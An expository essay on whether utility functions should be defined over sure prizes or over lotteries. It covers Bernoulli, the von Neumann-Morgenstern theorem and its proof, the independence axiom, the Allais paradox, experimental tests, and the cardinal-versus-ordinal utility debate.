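# Should utility be defined over sure prizes or over lotteries?

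## Prizes, lotteries, acts and what a utility function represents

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to the things a person might receive or choose, with higher numbers for the things the person prefers. Economists use these functions to describe how people shop, invest and buy insurance. Philosophers and statisticians use them to work out what someone should choose when the result is uncertain. Their standard method is to calculate each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products.

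Textbooks usually trace the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 was trying to explain a coin game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ᵏ dollars if that happens on flip k. A win of $2 has probability 1/2, a win of $4 has probability 1/4, and so on, so each possible flip adds $1 to the average winnings and the average is infinite. Yet gamblers would pay no more than $2 to $4 to play. According to Schmeidler and Wakker's *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* (1990), Bernoulli's explanation was that a gambler cares about the logarithm of the gain. The average of the logarithms is log 4, so the game is worth $4 to such a person.

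Bernoulli's function assigns a number to each amount of money, and a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of these numbers. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started instead from a person's preferences among gambles and derived the function on sums of money from them. Other theorists have since defined utility functions on whole gambles. Decision theorists still disagree about whether utility should be defined on sums of money or on gambles, partly because they are asking different questions.

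### Three kinds of thing to rank

Suppose Anna will end up with €0, €50 or €100. Each sum is a **prize**, meaning something she receives for certain. Prizes can also be non-monetary, such as good or bad health in Sarin and Wakker's *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility* (1997). Many authors call prizes "consequences".

A **lottery** is a list of prizes with stated probabilities, such as a 3/4 chance of €100 and a 1/4 chance of €0. A roulette wheel can produce such probabilities. Theorists routinely treat a lottery that gives €50 with probability 1 as the same thing as the €50 prize.

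An **act** is an option whose outcome depends on which event occurs, where the events have no stated probabilities. Suppose two horses, s and t, run a race and exactly one wins. A bet on s gives Anna €100 if s wins and €0 if t wins. She may have an opinion about the horses' chances, but nobody has told her what they are, and another bettor may reasonably disagree with her. The horse race comes from a 1963 paper by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, and decision theorists have used it so often that they now speak of "horse lotteries" and "horse events" even in examples without horses.

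With three prizes and two horses, there are nine acts of this kind. Three of them, the constant acts, pay the same prize whichever horse wins. A ranking of acts therefore includes the sure prizes, because having €50 for certain is the same as holding the act that yields €50 whether s or t wins.

Once Anna settles on probabilities for the two horses, every act becomes a lottery. If she gives each horse a chance of 1/2, the bet on s and the bet on t both become an even chance of €100 or nothing. She may still prefer the bet on s, perhaps because she once rode that horse. A ranking of acts can represent this preference, but a ranking of lotteries can't, because the two bets are the same lottery. Chu and Halpern prove more generally, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, that acts can model every preference among lotteries, but some preferences among acts have no counterpart among lotteries.

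### What it means to represent a preference

A function **represents** a person's preferences if it gives one option a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers the first, and gives two options the same number exactly when the person is indifferent between them. The numbers record preferences the person already has.

Not every set of preferences can be represented by a utility function. If Anna preferred tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, the number for tea would have to be larger than itself. Preferences must therefore be transitive, which rules out such cycles. They must also be complete, meaning that she can compare any two options, because any two numbers can be compared. These two conditions are enough for a finite set of options, though completeness is the more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) raises the question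 of whether a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

These conditions give an **ordinal** utility function, which means that only the order of the numbers matters. If Anna prefers more money to less, the utilities of €0, €50 and €100 can be 0, 1 and 2, or equally −3, 7 and 1,000. Early in the twentieth century, economists found that they could recover the essentials of the theory of consumer demand from the order alone.

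Anna's ranking of the three prizes is not enough to rank gambles over them. Suppose we assign 0 to €0, 1 to €50 and 3 to €100. An even chance of €0 or €100 then has an average of 1.5, which is higher than the 1 for a sure €50. If we change the 3 to 1.5, the order of the prizes stays the same, but the gamble's average falls to 0.75, below the 1 for the sure €50. The comparison reverses although Anna's preferences have not changed, so averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless.

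What is missing is how far €50 lies along the way from €0 to €100. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed to find out with a lottery. Offer Anna a choice between €50 for certain and a chance p of €100 with €0 otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. Say that this happens at p = 3/4. Set the utility of €0 at 0 and the utility of €100 at 1. If she values lotteries by their expected utility, then €50 must have the utility

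3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

If an analyst instead starts the scale at 1 and ends it at 5, €50 gets 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. A function of this sort is **cardinal**, meaning that once the analyst picks a zero and a unit, every other number is fixed. Any two versions u and u′ of the same cardinal function are related by u′ = a·u + b with a positive, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are. Here u′ = 4u + 1. On either scale, the step from €0 to €50 is three times the step from €50 to €100, so comparisons between steps are now meaningful.

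Even a cardinal function does not give absolute amounts of utility, because its zero is arbitrary. It also does not allow comparisons between people. A second person, Ben, might also be indifferent at 3/4 and yet care enormously about all three sums, while Anna hardly cares about any of them.

In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) point out that Anna's function is cardinal only if the analyst insists on computing the value of a lottery as an expected utility. Without that condition, the analyst could square every expected utility. The value of a sure €50 would fall from 0.75 to 0.5625, and that of an even chance of €100 or €0 from 0.5 to 0.25. The lotteries would stay in the same order, so the squares would represent Anna's preferences as well as the original values did. But the value of the even-chance lottery would no longer be the average of the values of its prizes,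 which would still be 0.5. Baccelli and Mongin therefore call the function on prizes "relatively cardinal", meaning cardinal relative to the expected-utility format. The function on lotteries, taken without that format, is merely ordinal. They think many of the post-war economists who argued about von Neumann and Morgenstern's result missed this distinction.

### Three questions that get run together

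The question of whether utility should be defined over prizes or lotteries could be about what the utility function takes as its argument, what an act yields, or what the numbers measure. Each of these can be answered without settling the other two.

Start with the argument of the function. A function on prizes consists, in Anna's case, of just three numbers: 0, 3/4 and 1. A function on lotteries needs a number for every possible combination of probabilities, and there are infinitely many. The link between them is the formula

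U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the lottery L gives prize xᵢ with probability pᵢ, the small u is the function on prizes and the large U is the function on lotteries. As long as this formula holds, the choice between u and U is bookkeeping. Chu and Halpern observe that theorists often let the utility function take lotteries as its input precisely because the extension from prizes is so easy, and applying U to a lottery with only one possible prize gives back u.

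The choice between the two definitions matters when the formula fails. Suppose that Ben has the same three numbers as Anna, but dislikes not knowing what he will get and takes 0.1 off the value of any lottery with more than one possible prize. He is then indifferent between €50 for certain and an 85% chance of €100, since 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. If both chances are halved, a 50% chance of €50 is worth 0.375 − 0.1 = 0.275 to him and a 42.5% chance of €100 is worth 0.425 − 0.1 = 0.325, so he prefers the ticket for €100. A function on lotteries can represent these preferences, but no function on prizes can do so through the formula. With utilities of 0 for €0 and 1 for €100, Ben's indifference requires a utility of exactly 0.85 for €50, while his preference between the two tickets requires less than 0.85. Ben violates the independence axiom, the condition that mixing two lotteries with a third, in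 the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Three numbers and the formula can describe a person's preferences only if those preferences satisfy this axiom.

What an act should yield is a separate matter. In the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, an act yields a prize once the event is known, as the bet on horse s does. Anscombe and Aumann let an act yield a lottery, so that the race comes first and a spin of the wheel may follow it. The formula for acts has the same shape as the one for lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets the two side by side, and the only difference is that the person's own probabilities for the events replace the stated ones. If Anna gives horse s a chance of 0.6, her options look like this:

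| Option | If s wins | If t wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 for certain | €50 | €50 | 0.75 |
| Bet on s | €100 | €0 | 0.60 |
| Bet on t | €0 | €100 | 0.40 |
| Two-stage act | fair coin flip for €100 or €0 | €50 | 0.60 |

The last line comes from 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75. To calculate it, Anna needs a utility for the coin flip, which is a lottery. This makes it easy to confuse the argument of the utility function with the outcome of an act. In a theory with two-stage acts, outcomes are lotteries, so a function on outcomes is a function on lotteries. But the table uses only her utilities for the three prizes and her probabilities for the horses.

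How a theorist defines acts determines what she has to assume. Savage's axioms can hold only if there are infinitely many possible states of the world, and a race between two horses has only two. To apply his theorem to the race, she has to add states, for instance by supposing that a coin is also tossed infinitely many times. Anscombe and Aumann can leave the race as it is, but they have to assume that Anna can rank infinitely many two-stage acts, most of which no bookmaker would offer.

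Both approaches have the drawback of including imaginary options. Schmeidler and Wakker describe a person with three real options and four possible prizes. Eight states are enough to cover every way the options might turn out, but a Savage-style ranking over those states has to include all 65,536 ways of assigning prizes to them, and 65,533 of these are merely conceivable. Sarin and Wakker credit the two-stage set-up with simpler axioms and proofs, and many theorists have accepted its imaginary options in return. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026), a study of choice when people do not know the probabilities, still uses this set-up, with finitely many states, finitely many prizes and acts that yield lotteries.

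Anna's function puts €50 three quarters of the way from €0 to €100. This could be because the first €50 matters three times as much to her as the second. It could also be that both matter about equally and she dislikes taking chances, so she would give up a sure €50 only for a large probability of €100. Her choices among lotteries fit both explanations. A function derived from choices among lotteries is a **risky utility**. A **riskless utility** is a function on prizes derived from something else, such as Anna's judgment that she would gain more by going from €0 to €50 than by going from €50 to €100. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto considered judgments of this kind and set them aside as too imprecise for science. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt showed, without using lotteries, that a person who makes them consistently has a cardinal utility function.

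So there are two ways to construct a cardinal function on the same three prizes, and logic doesn't require the results to agree. Some economists would deny that there is anything to compare. Baccelli and Mongin use "ordinalism" for the view that a preference is only a disposition to rank options. For an ordinalist, "how much more" Anna prefers one prize to another has no meaning beyond what her choices among lotteries reveal.

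Much practical work depends on the answer. A hospital might ask patients what risk of death they would accept to be cured of a chronic illness, and use their answers to assign a number to life with that illness. The number is a fair guide to whether those patients would want a dangerous operation. If the hospital also uses it to decide how bad the illness is, and so how much to spend on relieving it with safe treatments, it assumes that risky and riskless utility are the same.

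## Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, from lotteries to prizes

Anna's 3/4 and the hospital's number both depend on the assumption that people value lotteries by their expected utility. In the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from simpler ones. If a person's preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions, we can assign each prize a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, even if she has never calculated anything.

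Later theorists tidied up the conditions. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, uses a version that Savage and the economist Milton Friedman published in 1952. It needs some notation for mixtures. If L and N are lotteries, αL + (1 − α)N is the lottery that gives the person L with probability α and N otherwise, multiplied out into a single list of prizes and chances. The axioms are:

1. Ordering: her preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive.
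2. Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of L and N is worse than M.
3. Independence: for any lottery N and any α strictly between 0 and 1, she finds L at least as good as M exactly when she finds αL + (1 − α)N at least as good as αM + (1 − α)N.

### The proof

A third person, Clara, may also end up with €0, €50 or €100, and she prefers more money to less. The argument is the same for any finite list of prizes with a best and a worst. A p-ticket is a lottery that pays €100 with probability p and €0 otherwise.

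The first step is to show that Clara prefers tickets with a larger p. She prefers €100 to €0, so by independence she still prefers the first when each is mixed with a 40% chance of €0. This means she prefers a 60% ticket to €0. A 45% ticket is equivalent to a 3/4 chance of a 60% ticket and a 1/4 chance of €0. A 60% ticket is equivalent to a 3/4 chance of a 60% ticket and a 1/4 chance of another 60% ticket. These mixtures differ only in the last quarter, and Clara prefers a 60% ticket to €0, so by independence she prefers the 60% ticket to the 45% ticket. The same reasoning works for any two tickets.

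In step two, we match every lottery with a ticket. Let L be any lottery. By independence, replacing its prizes with €100 one at a time never makes it worse, so L is no better than €100. Similarly, L is no worse than €0. By step one, there is a single cut-off c such that Clara prefers L to every p-ticket with p < c and prefers every p-ticket with p > c to L. If she preferred the c-ticket to L, then by continuity she would also prefer some mixture of the c-ticket and €0 to L. But that mixture is a ticket with a chance below c, so she must prefer L to it, a contradiction. Mixing the c-ticket with €100 likewise rules out her preferring L to the c-ticket, so she is indifferent between them. Let U(L) = c. Since she prefers tickets with higher chances, she prefers L to M exactly when U(L) > U(M), so U represents her preferences.

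Step three is the important one. Clara is indifferent between L and the U(L)-ticket, and between M and the U(M)-ticket. In the mixture αL + (1 − α)M, replace L with its ticket. By independence she doesn't mind. Replace M with its ticket, and she doesn't mind that either. The result is a mixture of two tickets, which is itself a ticket, and its chance of €100 is αU(L) + (1 − α)U(M). Therefore

U(αL + (1 − α)M) = αU(L) + (1 − α)U(M).

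This means U is linear in probabilities.

The last step is to define a utility function on prizes, with u(x) equal to the value of U for the lottery that gives prize x for certain. We can build any lottery from its prizes by mixing two at a time. For example, a lottery with chances of 20%, 50% and 30% is a 20% chance of the first prize and an 80% chance of a mixture of the other two. Applying the linearity formula at each stage gives U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), the expected-utility formula.

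Suppose Clara finds €50 exactly as good as a ticket with a 60% chance of €100 and a 40% chance of nothing. If we set u(€0) = 0 and u(€100) = 1, then u(€50) = 0.6. Now suppose she is offered a coin flip between €50 and €100. If we replace the €50 with the 60% ticket, her total chance of €100 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. She should therefore prefer the coin flip to a 75% ticket, and an 85% ticket to the coin flip. In the same way, her valuation of €50 determines her choice between any two lotteries over the three prizes.

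The converse is easy to prove. If someone ranks lotteries by expected utility, mixing L and M with the same N adds the same amount to both sides, so the comparison cannot change. The proof also shows why the function on prizes is cardinal. Since Clara is indifferent between €50 and the 60% ticket, any function whose expected value represents her preferences must put the utility of €50 60% of the way from that of €0 to that of €100. Whether the 60% measures anything beyond her choices among lotteries is a separate dispute.

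### What independence adds

Ordering and a suitable form of continuity guarantee that some function on lotteries represents the preferences. Mongin (1997) explains in *Expected Utility Theory* that independence allows this function to be written as the expected value of the utilities of the prizes.

Suppose Dora gives the three prizes the same values as Clara: 0, 0.6 and 1. To value a lottery, she computes the expected utility and then subtracts 0.2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the chance of getting nothing. Her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and she always prefers to shift probability from a worse prize to a better one. But she values a 50% ticket at 0.45, while Clara values it at 0.5. As with Ben, we need a function on lotteries to describe her, and that function is only ordinal, because no expected-utility formula singles out one version of it.

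The economist Jacob Marschak drew the lotteries over three prizes as points in a triangle, with the chance of the worst prize along the bottom and the chance of the best prize up the side. Ordering and continuity give a map of indifference curves that never cross. Independence also makes the curves parallel straight lines, so their slope is all we need to know about a person's preferences among these lotteries. Clara's slope is 1.5, which means she needs 1.5 percentage points more chance of €100 for every point of added risk of getting nothing. Anna, who gives €50 a utility of 0.75, has a slope of 3.

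Dora's curves bend, but a short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, and the economist Mark Machina built a theory on this. Near any one lottery, Dora's preferences look like those of an expected-utility maximiser, so in a sense she does have utilities for prizes, but they depend on the lottery. Near lotteries with almost no chance of nothing, she acts as if €50 had a utility of about 0.67, and near lotteries that almost certainly pay nothing, as if it had a utility of 0.5. She is thus more cautious when her prospects are good, which is the pattern that, according to Mongin, Machina proposed for people in general.

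### The axiom that was missing from the book

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence. For several years this puzzled their readers, some of whom could see that expected utility required it.

Fishburn and Wakker reconstruct what happened in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, a "utility" corresponds to an indifference class, a set of lotteries among which the person is indifferent, and is not itself a number. For Clara, €50 and the 60% ticket belong to the same class. Von Neumann and Morgenstern observed that people can combine lotteries with probabilities, concluded that the same must hold for the utilities attached to them, and so mixed the classes directly.

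But suppose a lottery gives half a chance of the class that contains €50, and €0 otherwise. If we pick €50 to stand for the class, the lottery is a 50% chance of €50. If we pick the 60% ticket, it is a 30% chance of €100. The mixture of classes is well defined only if Clara is indifferent between these two lotteries, and independence guarantees that she is. Dora violates independence. She finds €50 as good as a ticket of about 65%, but half a chance of €50 is worth 0.25 to her and half a chance of that ticket is worth 0.28, so half a chance of the class is not well defined for her.

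Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their step to adding masses. If you replace an object on a scale with another of equal mass, the total mass stays the same. Fishburn and Wakker reply that physicists have established this by experiment, whereas experiments on risky choice have produced evidence against the corresponding condition for lotteries.

Norman Dalkey noticed the hidden independence condition in 1949, but his observation got little attention. Marschak and John Nash each stated independence as an axiom in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, without explaining how the book's proof worked without it. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud published the first explanation in *Note on von Neumann-Morgenstern's Strong Independence Axiom* (1952). The book contained no mathematical error, because the axiom was built into the choice of what to mix.

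### Samuelson's defence

Once the axiom had been stated explicitly, it needed a defence. The best-known one came from Paul Samuelson, already a leading American economist, who had begun as a severe critic of expected utility. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016) recounts his conversion.

Accounts differ on what changed Samuelson's mind in 1950. Fishburn and Wakker credit Savage's argument about making book against people who violate the axiom, followed by a reason that Samuelson found for himself and liked better. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a blog post based on Moscati's research, credits one sentence in a letter from Savage, which said in essence that if option II is at least as good as option I whatever happens, and better in some possible event, any sane person prefers II.

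Samuelson's own reason for accepting independence, given in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), is that the outcomes of a lottery are "mutually-exclusive". Ordinary goods can affect each other's value. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, so a shopper's preference between a left shoe and a hat may reasonably depend on what else is in the basket. But someone who holds a mixture of L and N will get only one of them, so N cannot make L more or less useful. Samuelson therefore sees no reason for N to affect her choice between L and M.

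The strength of Savage's sentence depends on whether an option can yield lotteries or only final prizes. Clara will get N if a coin lands tails, and she must choose whether to get L or M if it lands heads. If L counts as what she gets on heads, the sentence implies that she should prefer the option with L whenever she prefers L to M, which is independence. If only final prizes count, the sentence requires only that a better prize in some event makes the option better. Dora agrees with that and still violates independence, so a sane person could accept Savage's sentence about prizes and reject it about lotteries.

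### Allais's problem

In May 1952 Savage and Samuelson defended expected utility at a conference in Paris, where the French economist Maurice Allais led the opposition. Allais's most famous argument asks for two choices, with prizes in millions of French francs:

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: 100 for certain | B: 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
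| Second | C: 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | D: 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing |

Allais held that very prudent people would choose A and D, and would be right to. No function on prizes can agree with them. If someone maximises expected utility and prefers A to B, then

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(100) from both sides:

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

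If she also prefers D to C, then

0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) < 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(0) from both sides:

0.11u(100) < 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are.

This counts against the theory as a whole. Mongin shows how to attribute the conflict to independence. Let ℓ be a lottery that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Then A is an 11% chance of 100 with 100 otherwise, and B is an 11% chance of ℓ with 100 otherwise. C is an 11% chance of 100 with nothing otherwise, and D is an 11% chance of ℓ with nothing otherwise. In each choice, the remaining 89% is the same for both options, so independence reduces both choices to whether 100 is better than ℓ. Choosing A implies that 100 is better, while choosing D implies that ℓ is better.

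Allais replied to Samuelson that the parts of a lottery can affect each other before the draw even though the person never receives both. The 89% chance of 100 makes A a certainty, and a prudent person may put great weight on certainty. In the second choice she will probably get nothing whichever option she picks, so there is no certainty to protect.

Dora's way of valuing lotteries fits these choices. Suppose she gives nothing, 100 and 500 the values 0, 0.91 and 1. With her deduction of 0.2 × q × (1 − q), A is worth 0.910 and B 0.908, while C is worth 0.081 and D 0.082, so she chooses A and D, though by narrow margins. The problem is therefore an objection to rebuilding the value of lotteries from prizes, but not to the idea of a function on lotteries.

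Some early experimenters tried to find out whether choosing this way is irrational by letting people reconsider. According to Mongin, MacCrimmon in 1968 gave business people written arguments for both patterns and then interviewed them, and they moved towards independence. But people may defer to an interviewer. Slovic and Tversky dropped the interview in 1974, and 17 of their 29 subjects ended up with Allais's pattern after reading the arguments. When they asked a second group to rate the arguments before choosing, the ratings tended to favour Allais but the choices conformed to expected utility. At most, these results count against Samuelson's claim in Paris that the axioms follow from the very notion of rationality, since many people kept Allais's pattern after reading the case against it.

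### How much of the trouble is independence?

Experimenters after Allais mostly tested independence with pairs of choices like his, and assumed that subjects had well-ordered preferences. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, tested all the axioms together. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2026.

They recruited 168 students at Berkeley and UCLA, who each made 50 decisions. Each decision involved three equally likely events and an asset for each event, which paid one token if that event occurred. The prices of the assets changed between decisions, and the student spent a fixed budget on any combination of them. At the end, the computer picked one decision at random and paid it out in dollars.

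The researchers then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely each student's choices fit three increasingly strict theories. A score of 0.95 means the choices fit the theory if we overlook mistakes that waste up to 5% of the budget. The loosest theory allows any utility function that increases with the number of tokens. The next also requires the student to respect stochastic dominance, meaning that she never chooses a lottery when she could afford one with at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some. The strictest is expected utility.

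| Theory | Students with a perfect score | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| Also respects stochastic dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

The average score was 0.875 for the middle theory and 0.852 for expected utility. On average, then, students fell 0.125 short of a perfect score even without independence, and adding independence lowered the average by only another 0.023. The first gap was larger than the second for 85.1% of the 168 students, and 65 students had no second gap.

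Respecting dominance does not guarantee a high score on expected utility. Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who chose at random, except that they always respected dominance, and only about a fifth of them scored above 0.9. The test could therefore have detected large departures from independence if the students had made them.

This result counts against the theories that economists built to accommodate Allais, because nearly all of them drop independence and keep ordering and dominance. It doesn't much support expected utility either, which five students in six failed at the 0.95 level. The experiment is also weak evidence about the situation Allais had in mind, because its three events were equally likely and no student ever had to weigh a certainty against a 1% chance of nothing. In older data from 46 subjects whose events had unequal probabilities, the departures from ordering and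 dominance were only about as large as the departures from independence. A follow-up, *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), finds that people are as consistent with expected utility when they don't know the probabilities as when they do.

The largest drop in the last column, from 63.1% to 28.0%, comes with dominance. Suppose two events are equally likely, and a token costs 1 for the first event and 2 for the second. A student who buys one of the first and two of the second pays 5. She could have bought two of the first and one of the second for 4, with the same chances of ending up with one token or two. We can call her choice a mistake only if we assume she doesn't care which event brings her the larger prize.

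### Only the probabilities matter

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences among lotteries, and a lottery is only a list of prizes and their chances. Its axioms can apply to gambles only if a person is indifferent between any two gambles that generate the same lottery. Fishburn and Wakker state this assumption separately. Anna, who prefers to bet on the horse she once rode, violates it if she thinks the horses are equally likely to win and the bets pay the same.

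The assumption also implies that the number of draws it takes to reach a prize doesn't matter. The proof treated a 3/4 chance of a 60% ticket as a 45% ticket, although a person might enjoy the suspense of a second draw or hate it. The argument that Allais's choices violate independence relied on the same assumption when it rewrote B as an 11% chance of ℓ. A defender of independence can therefore accept Allais's choices and reject the rewriting. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) goes further and suggests recasting the whole dispute between Allais and Savage as one about transitivity and the principle that only the distribution over outcomes matters.

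When the prizes are a few sums of money, the assumption looks harmless for most people, most of the time. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane found a case where it fails for reasons unrelated to horses or suspense. They consider gambles with no upper limit on their utility, and add two principles. The first is that a gamble that is better than another by the same fixed amount in every outcome is strictly better. The second is that a person who is indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between doing nothing and receiving one gamble while handing over the other.

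Bernoulli's coin game shows the conflict. Let Z be that game with the payments in units of utility, so that taking logarithms won't help. Toss another fair coin, and define two more gambles:

- X pays 2 if the coin lands heads, and twice whatever Z pays if it lands tails.
- Y pays twice whatever Z pays if the coin lands heads, and 2 if it lands tails.

X pays 2 with probability 1/2. Otherwise it pays double Z, so it pays 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. X is therefore the same lottery as Z, and so is Y. If only the lottery matters, the person is indifferent between X, Y and Z.

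By the swap principle, X − Z and Z − Y are each as good as nothing, so she is indifferent between them. By the same principle, their difference, X + Y − 2Z, is also as good as nothing. But however the coins land, one of X and Y pays 2 and the other pays 2Z, so X + Y − 2Z is always 2. A certain gain of 2 units would then be as good as nothing, which the first principle forbids.

Keeping both principles requires allowing a person to prefer one gamble to another that has the same prizes with the same probabilities. Her preferences then depend on which events yield which prizes, so no function on lotteries can represent them. The swap principle is easier to doubt, because a person might be indifferent between two such games and still refuse to owe anyone the proceeds of either. Another way to avoid the conflict is to deny that utility is unlimited. Clara has a best prize and a worst one, so all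 her utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the conflict never arises for her.

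## The dispute over what the function on prizes measures

Clara's 0.6 for €50 comes entirely from her choices among lotteries. In the 1940s and 1950s economists argued about whether such a number also measures how much the money is worth to her. Part of the confusion came from the formula, which Bernoulli had used two centuries earlier to average numbers that were supposed to measure how much money is worth to a person.

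### Bernoulli's explanation of caution

In his 1738 paper, published in English in *Econometrica* in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, Bernoulli describes a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. Bernoulli thought the man could sensibly sell it for 9,000, although it pays 10,000 on average, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. A thousand ducats matter more to a poor man than to a rich one, so the two should value the ticket differently.

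To put numbers on this, Bernoulli assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what the person already owns. If someone with wealth x gains a small amount dx, her utility rises by b·dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up these small rises from her initial wealth a gives

u(x) = b log(x/a).

If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair game, each will end up with 50 or 150. The average of the logarithms of these two amounts is the logarithm of √(50 × 150), or about 86.6, so each player loses the equivalent of more than 13 ducats by playing. A player who starts with 200 and stakes 50 loses the equivalent of only about 6.

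The same calculation explains insurance. A Petersburg merchant has a cargo worth 10,000 rubles at sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. An insurer asks 800 rubles to cover it, though the average loss is only 500. By Bernoulli's reckoning, the merchant should buy the insurance if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and anyone with more than 14,243 rubles could sensibly sell it to him.

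Bernoulli made two separate claims. The first is that each further ducat is worth less to a person than the one before, which could be true or false even in a world without gambling. He supported it with observations about rich and poor, and admitted exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom. The second, which he simply adopted as a rule, is that people should value a gamble at the average worth of its possible results.

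He was not the first to think this way. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, quotes a 1728 letter in which the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer observes that 100 million gives more satisfaction than 10 million, but not ten times as much. Cramer suggested measuring the "moral value" of a sum by its square root.

### A function that only predicts choices

Economists kept Bernoulli's first claim for a long time. Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist around 1900, used it to explain why a rich man takes a cab in rain that a poor man walks through. Savage replied in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) that this explanation adds nothing to the observation that rich people pay more to avoid discomfort. If people choose only among sure things, any increasing function of money fits their choices, so the shape of the function is arbitrary.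 Savage found it "mystical" to talk about the worth of money apart from probability, and doubly so to assume that people maximise the average of that worth.

If each extra pound is worth less than the last, someone who maximises expected utility will never accept a fair gamble, yet people accept unfair ones every day. Marshall concluded that utility maximisation does not explain choices involving risk. Friedman and Savage argued in 1948 that he should have given up diminishing marginal utility instead. *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) quotes them pointing out that Marshall did not need diminishing marginal utility, or any quantitative notion of utility, to analyse riskless choices. Without the assumption of diminishing marginal utility, the utility function can take whatever shape fits people's behaviour towards risk. Friedman and Savage drew one that flattens in some ranges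 of wealth and steepens in others, so that one person could buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

Friedman and Savage expected readers to object that nobody consults "a wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. They answered that the theory only requires people to behave as if they calculated expected utilities, and that economists should judge it by its predictions. They had few direct tests to offer, but in 1952 they argued that the axioms are so plausible that people probably avoid flagrant violations of them, and counted this as indirect evidence. Starmer objects that a person can sincerely accept a principle and still break it. The argument therefore needs a further reason to think that people follow the principles they accept, which Allais's problem makes hard to assume.

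Von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves encouraged the older reading. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out which preference is stronger, they proposed offering him a choice between a cup of coffee and an even chance of tea or milk. If he takes the coffee, its utility is more than halfway from milk's to tea's, and they took this to mean that he prefers coffee to milk more strongly than tea to coffee.

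Most economists who wrote about the theory in the next decade refused to draw that conclusion. Marschak's *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950) defined utility as the quantity whose mathematical expectation a rational person maximises, and called it "measurable" in this sense. Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951. He denied that the numbers stood for an amount of good in the outcome, which he thought was "a meaningless concept" (quoted in Quiggin, *Expected utility*). He concluded that our intuitions about diminishing marginal utility have no bearing on the shape of the function.

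In 1951 William Baumol objected that the theory's axioms restrict people's preferences arbitrarily. By 1958 he objected instead to the word "cardinal". A post on Econlib quotes him as saying that the new index is "just an ordinal measure" in the sense the older economists had in mind. An analyst can use Clara's 0.6 to predict her choice between two other lotteries, but her preference for €100 over €50 has no size that the remaining 0.4 could measure.

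Daniel Ellsberg's 1954 article on "measurable utility" was more conciliatory. He allowed that a person could have both the riskless utility that the older economists believed in and a risky one, as long as nobody assumed the two would match.

Savage thought that much of the quarrel was about terminology. Critics said that a utility function could only be ordinal. Savage replied, much as Baccelli and Mongin did later, that the function is cardinal only relative to the expected-utility formula. He thought von Neumann and Morgenstern had confused their readers by using a word that already had another meaning, a choice he called "a mistake in tactics".

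Savage accordingly tested Bernoulli's logarithm against gambles. Someone worth a million dollars whose utility was the logarithm of her wealth would be indifferent between keeping her million and flipping a coin that left her with either ten thousand dollars or a hundred million. Savage found this preposterous, and agreed with Cramer that the utility of money must have an upper limit.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa collected the common mistakes in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*. Applied to Clara, their warnings run as follows:

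- She does not prefer €50 to a 50% ticket because its utility is higher. Her preference came first, and the analyst chose the numbers to fit it.
- She has no reason to prefer €50 to a 60% ticket on the ground that the ticket's utility could turn out to be 0 or 1 while that of €50 is fixed. Her attitude to the risk is already in the 0.6.
- Although 0.6 is more than 0.4, it does not follow that going from €0 to €50 means more to her than going from €50 to €100.
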